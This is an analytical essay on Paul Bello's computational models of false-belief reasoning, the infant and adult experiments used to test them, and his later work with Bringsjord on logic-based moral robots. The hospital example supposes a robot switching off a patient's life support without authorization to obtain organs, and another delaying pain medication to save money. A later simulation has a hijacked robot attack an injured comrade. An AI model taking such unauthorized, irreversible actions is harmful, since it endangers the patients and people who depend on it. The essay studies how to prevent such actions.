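Their experiment is a useful test of the attention model, but the model may pass it for the wrong reason. As described, the model learns to associate lines of sight with failed predictions, whichever way the predictions fail. A psychic ending would strengthen that association, so the model, like the children, would keep attending to the character's line of sight. It would do the same even if everyone it met were psychic, because nothing in the description checks whether refocusing would have given a better prediction.

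The 2007 model mixes simulation with explicit rules, and a later mixed model shows how such a model could be compared with children. In Asakura and Inui (2016), *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children*, a child sometimes projects her own belief onto another person and sometimes reasons from what that person could see. If small errors are ignored, her chance of passing a false-belief test is her chance of understanding that people can hold different beliefs multiplied by her chance of understanding that someone who hasn't looked doesn't know. Researchers can measure all three chances separately, and the product fitted several sets of preschool data well. Asakura and Inui thought no earlier model had combined theory and simulation, so they had apparently missed the Polyscheme work.

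### Infants and the ball behind the screen

A more serious challenge came from a nonverbal experiment with infants, which Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005. As Berthiaume and colleagues describe it, 15-month-olds watched someone hide an object in one of two boxes. The object then moved, either while she watched or while she was away. Infants looked longer when she searched in the box that didn't match her belief, whether the belief was true or false. If they were predicting her search from what she had seen, they already had the habit that, in the 2007 model, develops more than two years later, at about age four.

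Kovács, Téglás and Endress (2010), in *The social sense*, went further and claimed that adults and seven-month-olds automatically register other people's beliefs. Adults watched a cartoon character and a ball that rolled behind a screen and sometimes rolled out again and away. The character left partway through, so it could miss the ball's last move. At the end the character came back, the screen fell, and participants pressed a key as soon as they saw the ball. The ball was there half the time, regardless of what had happened before, and the character's beliefs were irrelevant to the task.

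Adults were slowest when neither they nor the character expected the ball. They were faster when they expected it themselves or when only the character did. In a second experiment, a pile of boxes appeared at the end in place of the character, and the pattern was the same. When boxes replaced the character throughout, only the participants' own belief affected their speed. The character's belief influenced the infants' looking times in a similar way.

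In 2011, Bello built a Polyscheme model of the three adult experiments. When the model detects an agent, it creates a second perspective for that agent, and its rules copy an event into that perspective only if both the self and the agent saw the event. The rules for choosing an action accept beliefs from either perspective, so if either one places the ball behind the screen, the model presses the key while the screen is still half lowered. Otherwise, the model waits until the screen is down and uses extra processing cycles to consider an unnamed place where the ball might be.

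This partly answers the infant challenge, since Bello argues that infants already have the general abilities the model uses and so need no special module for minds. But the 2011 model doesn't learn. From the start, its rules separate what the self saw from what the other saw, a distinction that children take years to learn in the 2007 model. If infants have such rules, the 2007 model no longer explains why three-year-olds fail. Bello notes that the older tasks require children to understand words such as "think", but doesn't model that difficulty.

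Bello disclaimed any quantitative fit but reported correlations between the model's cycles and reaction times that he had roughly estimated from the published results. The correlations were r = .939 (p = .031) for the first experiment, .689 (p = .156) for the second and .968 (p = .016) for the third. With only four conditions in each, the two-sided p-value of a positive correlation is 1 − r, which gives .061, .311 and .032, so the printed p-values are one-sided. The first correlation is also high largely because of one slow condition, which Bello made slow in the model by adding the search for an unnamed place.

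The printed cycle counts for the other two experiments raise a further problem.

| Participant expects the ball | Character expects the ball | Cycles, experiment 2 | Cycles, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 305 | 343 |
| No | No | 330 | 419 |
| No | Yes | 300 | 343 |
| Yes | No | 310 | 419 |

Experiment 3 has no character, and the second column gives only the matching sequence of ball movements. According to the text, this experiment took fewer cycles than the second because the model had no second perspective to maintain, but every count is higher than in the second. The text also describes the model as slower when it doesn't know where the ball is, but the last two rows show the reverse. Somebody probably swapped those two numbers, but that wouldn't explain why all four counts for experiment 3 are higher than the text implies.

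### What became of the effect

The larger difficulty is that the human results may not show what the model was built to explain. Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind*, ran 13 experiments on adults and easily reproduced the statistical results of Kovács and colleagues. But participants were also slower when both they and the character expected the ball than when only the participants did, which automatic belief tracking doesn't predict. The same pattern appeared when a wall blocked the character's view, and even when there was no character.

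Phillips and colleagues traced the pattern to an attention check. Participants had to press another key when the character left, which happened later in some conditions than in others. They responded to the ball more slowly when this key press came closer to the end. When the check came at the same time in every condition, the pattern disappeared. FORRT's *The Social Sense*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful repeat of the original study in 2018, but replication alone can't settle the matter because a timing artefact would replicate just as well.

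El Kaddouri, Bardi and colleagues, in *Measuring spontaneous mentalizing with a ball detection task*, object that moving the check to the end leaves people free to ignore the character when it forms its belief. They kept the check at the character's exit and made the timing of events the same in all conditions. The 57 students responded about 30 milliseconds faster when they expected the ball themselves, and about 9 milliseconds faster when the character expected it. This is good evidence that timing isn't the only cause of the pattern, though it doesn't explain how Phillips and colleagues found the pattern with no character on the screen.

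Even if the small effect is real, it doesn't fit the 2011 model. Students were 20 to 27 milliseconds slower when only the character expected the ball than when they expected it themselves, but the model treats both beliefs as equally good reasons to press. The 2007 model suggests a way to fix this, since a belief that enters another person's world with less certainty could affect action less.

The model's early key press is harder to defend. When the ball has gone, a model that presses because somebody expects the ball would still press in three of the four conditions. The students did sometimes press when there was no ball, but El Kaddouri and colleagues found no reliable difference between conditions in how often they did so. The character's belief seems to have changed how quickly people reacted to a ball they saw, but not whether they pressed.

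Phillips and colleagues say that their experiments don't undermine the infant result, though they warn that the videos confound the character's beliefs with the timing and order of events. Alison Gopnik, a co-author of the Bayesian model, told Scientific American (*Seven-month-old babies can 'read minds'*) that infants might be sensitive to what others see without understanding beliefs the way four-year-olds do. Since then, Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy (2019), in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, described a growing number of failures to replicate tests that infer an understanding of belief from where people look. It remained unclear whether the ability was absent or the tests were too poor to detect it. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, still describes a gradual progression from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs.

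These doubts help the 2007 model more than the 2011 one. Hundreds of experiments show the change in preschoolers' spoken answers, and the less infants turn out to know, the more is left for children to learn before they are four.

Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, raise a problem for models of either kind. They argue that false-belief stories leave only one sensible answer, and so hide most of the work of deciding what someone thinks. Maxi might know that his mother always puts chocolate away in the cabinet, for example, and look there first. In the 2007 model, the program has to detect only one difference between self and Sue, their line of sight. If Sue also knew her mother's habits, the conflict resolver would have to select the difference that matters, and a list ranked by past errors would be little help in an unfamiliar kitchen.

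## From mindreading to moral machines

While Bello was working on the first Polyscheme model, he also wrote proposals in 2005 and 2006 for robots that would settle moral questions by formal proof. He wrote them with Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord, two colleagues at Rensselaer. By 2013, he and Bringsjord were arguing that a machine needs concepts such as free will and personhood to make moral judgments. They also argued that engineers should take these concepts from ordinary people, and they used the 2007 false-belief model to explore how people apply these concepts.

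### Proving that an action is permissible

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that a robot should do only what it can prove to be permissible. The proof uses a deontic logic, which adds operators for obligation and permission to ordinary logic. People first choose an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian or something else. Logicians then translate the code into formulas and add general truths about time and action, along with local facts such as a hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover searches for a proof that an action is permissible. If the prover can't reach a verdict, the robot stops and people work out the answer with the help of reasoning software.

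The main argument for this method is that testing can't guarantee good behaviour, because a robot that has passed every trial so far may fail the next one. A proof covers every case that fits its premises, but a person or another part of the robot has to supply those premises.

The worked example is set in an intensive care unit in an imagined 2020. One robot looks after a patient who is on life support but should recover, and a second looks after a patient who needs an expensive drug for severe pain. The first robot could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. The second could delay the drug to save the hospital money. The best outcome is that neither robot does this. Bringsjord and colleagues compare four codes, assuming that the robots always carry out their strictest obligations.

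| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | The first robot switches off life support | No |
| J* | The same, and the second robot delays the drug | No |
| O | The second robot does not delay the drug | No |
| O* | The same, and the first robot keeps life support on | Yes |

Code O requires nothing bad, but it fails because it places no obligation on the first robot. A program can catch gaps like this one, which is an advantage of the method.

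The robots never have to work out anyone's purpose, though. The first robot's bad option is to switch off life support without authorization to obtain organs, and the program represents all of that with the single symbol *term*. A robot deciding whether to stop a nurse who reached for the same switch would need to know what she was trying to do, since she might be following a doctor's order or replacing a faulty machine.

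Bringsjord and colleagues recognised that other people would cause trouble for their robots. They illustrate it with a paradox from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, here about a surgeon named Jones. Let *s* mean that Jones performs a life-saving operation, and *t* that he tells the patient he is going to. Four statements seem able to be true together:

1. Ought(*s*): he ought to operate.
2. Ought(*s* → *t*): it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
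3. ¬*s* → Ought(¬*t*): if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬*s*: he doesn't operate.

In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply Ought(*t*) and the last two imply Ought(¬*t*), but one of its axioms rules out having both. The logic therefore produces a contradiction when a person fails in a duty, and people in hospitals will sometimes fail in theirs. Other deontic logics avoid the contradiction, and Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to automate one.

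A better logic would still leave the robot with an incomplete picture of Jones. He may have refused to operate, forgotten, or believed that a colleague had already done it, and a robot working beside him should respond differently in each case. Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, cites and agrees with the passage about people who fail in their obligations. Briggs also points out that mistakes in perception or reasoning can make an ethical reasoner behave unethically by giving it the wrong inputs, even if its own reasoning is sound. Those inputs include what other people believe and intend.

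Logic can represent beliefs too. According to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Arkoudas and Bringsjord formalised the false-belief task in 2008, using a relative of the logic that Bello returned to in 2015. So the need to reason about beliefs doesn't by itself justify moving from logic to Polyscheme. Polyscheme's advantage is inheritance, which fills in the many ordinary beliefs that a stranger presumably shares with the model. Without some equivalent, a logical system's programmers have to state those beliefs one by one.

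### Judging intentions among civilians

International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous weapons couldn't do so, because many fighters wear no uniform and soldiers must recognise them by their conduct. It quoted Guarini and Bello, who wrote that picking out combatants in a mixed crowd "frequently requires the attribution of intention". In one of the report's examples, two children play with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A soldier who understood her fear would hold fire, but a machine might detect only someone running towards it and two people with guns.

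This example is harder than the false-belief task. The mother knows that the guns are toys but fears the soldier will think they are real. To understand why she is running, the soldier must recognise that she is worried about a false belief he might form. In Polyscheme, this would require one imagined world inside another, which the 2007 paper described as possible but did not demonstrate.

Guarini and Bello also remarked that a system without emotion couldn't predict other people's emotions or actions "based on its own states". Human Rights Watch used this remark to support a stronger claim, that only a soldier who has emotions can understand someone else's emotional state. The remark rules out only one method. A machine that feels no fear can't predict what a frightened mother will do by imagining itself in her place and checking what it feels, but it could apply a rule that parents run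 towards children in danger. The Polyscheme models make their predictions partly from rules of that kind, and they can predict that Sue will reach for a cookie without having that desire themselves. It is much less certain that anyone could write enough rules for a real battlefield, and Human Rights Watch was right to doubt it.

Human Rights Watch wanted the development of autonomous weapons to stop before humans were completely out of the loop. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it extended its case to peacetime because it expects police forces to use such weapons too.

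Bello drew a different conclusion from the same difficulty. By the time of his slides in *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, he was directing a programme in computational cognitive science at the US Office of Naval Research. He saw no foreseeable plan to remove humans from decisions about lethal force. He also thought targeting got too much attention compared with disaster relief, search and rescue, and medical robots. He argued that people were already building machines that would face moral questions, so the discussion should move from whether to build them to how. He thought unintelligent autonomy could be dangerous where robots work closely with people, and described his job as making it "less dumb".

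It is a weak argument to say that we should stop asking whether to build something because some people are already building it. But Bello's technical point doesn't depend on that argument. A search-and-rescue robot will do its job badly if it can't tell what an injured person wants or thinks is happening, regardless of what anyone decides about weapons.

Bello also called existing work a collection of "point solutions", in which researchers had formalised regulations, rules of engagement and the laws of war. He thought none of it came close to general moral competence or common sense. The criticism applies equally to the hospital robots of 2006. Bello wanted insights from moral psychologists, neuroscientists and experimental philosophers to guide machine design. He listed intention recognition and belief attribution among the programme's long-term goals.

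### The case for folk concepts

Bello and Bringsjord (2013), in *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, gave this position a philosophical argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that makes moral judgments needs concepts of free will, of a person, and of who can act morally or be wronged.
2. Philosophers have no widely accepted account of these things, and agreement doesn't seem to be coming.
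3. There is therefore little hope of a machine that always does the right thing according to some general ethical theory and can also explain its behaviour in a way people understand.
4. Machine ethicists should instead study the concepts behind ordinary people's moral intuitions, called folk concepts, and how these depend on the structure of the human mind.

Theory of mind enters at the fourth step. If people decide who is to blame partly by imagining themselves in someone else's position, then explaining blame requires explaining how they imagine this. Bello and Bringsjord contrast this way of judging with that of the idealised rational agents in much of philosophical ethics.

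Their case study concerns people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility, which is roughly when a person counts as the cause of what happened. These intuitions can depend on what someone thinks a person is. Joshua Knobe and Shaun Nichols, two experimental philosophers whose work Bello later discussed, distinguish three ideas of the self: the body, the person's mental states, and an executor that has those states and acts. For example, if a man breaks a window in a sudden rage, he caused the damage if his self includes his mental states, because the rage is part of him, but if his self is only the part that makes decisions, the rage seems more like something that happened to him.

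Bello and Bringsjord proposed that much of the variation in people's answers comes from how mindreading interacts with the way the mind organises its concepts. To explore this, they added constraints from research on psychological distance to the 2007 model. Psychological distance is how near or remote something seems, for example in time or space. According to the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about remote things more abstractly. This might affect mindreading because the 2007 model predicts what Sue will do by simulating being her, and a person who seems remote may be harder to simulate in detail.

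Bello and Bringsjord call their results initial. They conclude that studies of folk concepts can enrich theories of cognitive architecture and provide a more systematic way to interpret people's reported intuitions. These conclusions about psychology support the claim that mindreading helps explain some human moral judgments, but they don't bear on whether a machine with the same mechanisms would make good moral judgments.

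### Should a machine judge as people do?

The step from how people judge to how a machine should judge is the weakest part of the argument. A machine's need to explain itself to people doesn't show that it should judge as they do. A doctor can explain a diagnosis to someone who thinks cold weather causes colds, and must understand that belief to explain it well, without basing the diagnosis on the belief. Similarly, a robot could use a detailed model of folk ideas about blame to predict complaints and phrase its explanations while choosing its actions by another standard.

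Some human reactions are plainly bad to copy. Bello's slides include the case of Juliet, an imaginary white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but when she looks at a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. Someone building a moral machine would presumably want to reproduce Juliet's considered opinion and leave out her spontaneous reactions. Psychological distance raises the same problem. If people judged an act more harshly merely because it happened nearby, a faithful model of their judgment would include that tendency, and the engineer would need an independent reason to keep or remove it.

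There is also evidence that people hold robots and humans to different standards. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* describes an experiment by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, who varied whether a human or a robot faced a dilemma in which either acting or refraining could be controversial. People viewed the situation differently when it involved a robot. An engineer therefore could not use a model of how people judge one another to determine what people would accept from a machine.

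Bello and Bringsjord's argument works better for some concepts than for others. People blame, trust and hold one another responsible without agreeing on a theory of free will. A machine that takes part in these practices has to use the concepts much as its human partners do, or the machine and its partners will misunderstand each other. Ordinary usage therefore has some authority for these concepts. It has less authority on how to divide scarce drugs between patients, because people can share a concept of fairness and still be wrong about what is fair.

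In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben rejects imitating human psychology as a goal. He thinks that human moral psychology evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that engineers should work on that problem directly, taking whatever lessons from psychology are useful. His solution draws on the political philosopher John Rawls and leads to the maximin principle, which favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A self-driving car following this principle would choose the manoeuvre whose worst possible injury was mildest.

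This is a good reply to the claim that a machine should reach its verdicts as people do, but it doesn't remove the need for mindreading. Before the car can compare injuries, it has to predict where people will be. A pedestrian who has seen the car will probably stop at the kerb, while one who is looking the other way may step into the road because she falsely believes it is clear. The car needs something like the line-of-sight reasoning in the 2007 model to tell the two apart. Mindreading here supplies facts for the decision, so one can accept Bello's requirement without accepting that folk morality should determine what the car does.

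Others doubt that anyone should build moral machines. In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued that machine ethicists hadn't given good reasons for developing them and that commercial development should stop until they did. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied that developers have strong reasons to continue, provided they act responsibly, and that the useful question is which machines are appropriate for which purposes. The pedestrian example suggests a modest answer, in which a car can reason about what people see and believe but has no authority to judge them.

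### Knowing which actions are one's own

By 2015, Bello was at the Naval Research Laboratory and had turned from judgments about other people to what an agent must know about itself. In *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015) again set aside the metaphysics of free will and started from ordinary usage. They cite work by Andrew Monroe and colleagues showing that people call a choice free when it is intentional, fits the person's desires and is not constrained. People also tend not to call an action intentional if the agent was unaware of doing it, as when someone means to ring his sister and absent-mindedly dials his mother.

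The relevant awareness is first-personal. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, a shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for whoever is making the mess, and then realises that the torn bag is in his own trolley. He already believed that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he has a reason to look in his trolley only when he thinks "I am making a mess". The team represented this difference using the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus, a logic with operators for perceiving, knowing, believing, intending and being obliged, and a special marker for beliefs that agents have about themselves as themselves.

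They tested the idea on a simulated robot with an obligation to help injured comrades. A virus waits until the robot forms the intention to help, then takes over its actions and makes it attack the injured person. Without any special knowledge about its own actions, the robot reasons like this:

1. It sees itself attacking someone.
2. It knows that attacks cause injury.
3. By a general rule, anyone who does something while knowing its effects intended to do it.
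4. It therefore intended to attack, although it also intended to help.

Bello and colleagues consider this result absurd and add a rule about ownership. If a robot forms an intention to do something, perceives itself doing it and knows of nothing else that would have produced the result, its own intention was the cause. With this rule and a constraint for self-control, the simulated robot monitors what it is doing and foils the hijacking.

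The absurd conclusion comes from a faulty rule in the third step. The paper informally describes awareness as necessary for intentional action, but its formula treats awareness, together with doing the action, as sufficient to prove the intention. A man who watched his own arm jerk and knew that it would knock over a glass would meet that condition. The ownership rule fixes the problem for the robot's judgments about itself, but a robot with only the general rule would still misjudge another robot that had been hijacked. The virus in the story also conveniently takes over the robot's actions without affecting its self-monitoring.

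The simulation leaves out false belief, the problem Bello had worked on in 2006 and 2007. For simplicity, its agents perceive every event and state of affairs, so none of them can be out of the room when a cookie is moved. Ownership is a separate problem, and it is reasonable to isolate it. But a robot on a ward or in a rescue team would face both problems together, since it would have to judge people who act on mistaken beliefs while keeping track of its own part in what happens.

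A false-belief test would be a poor way to find out whether a machine can do this. The one-rule program of 2006 gave the right answer to the marker story without representing Susan's mind. Language models, which learn by predicting text, may also have been trained on the story of Maxi and his chocolate, in print since 1983, together with its answer. Bello's questions about Juliet are more demanding. He asked his audience what she believes, what she thinks she believes, and whether a black student in her class should trust her. To answer the last question, a machine would have to compare what Juliet sincerely says with how she treats her students, and work out what follows for someone whose grade depends on her.
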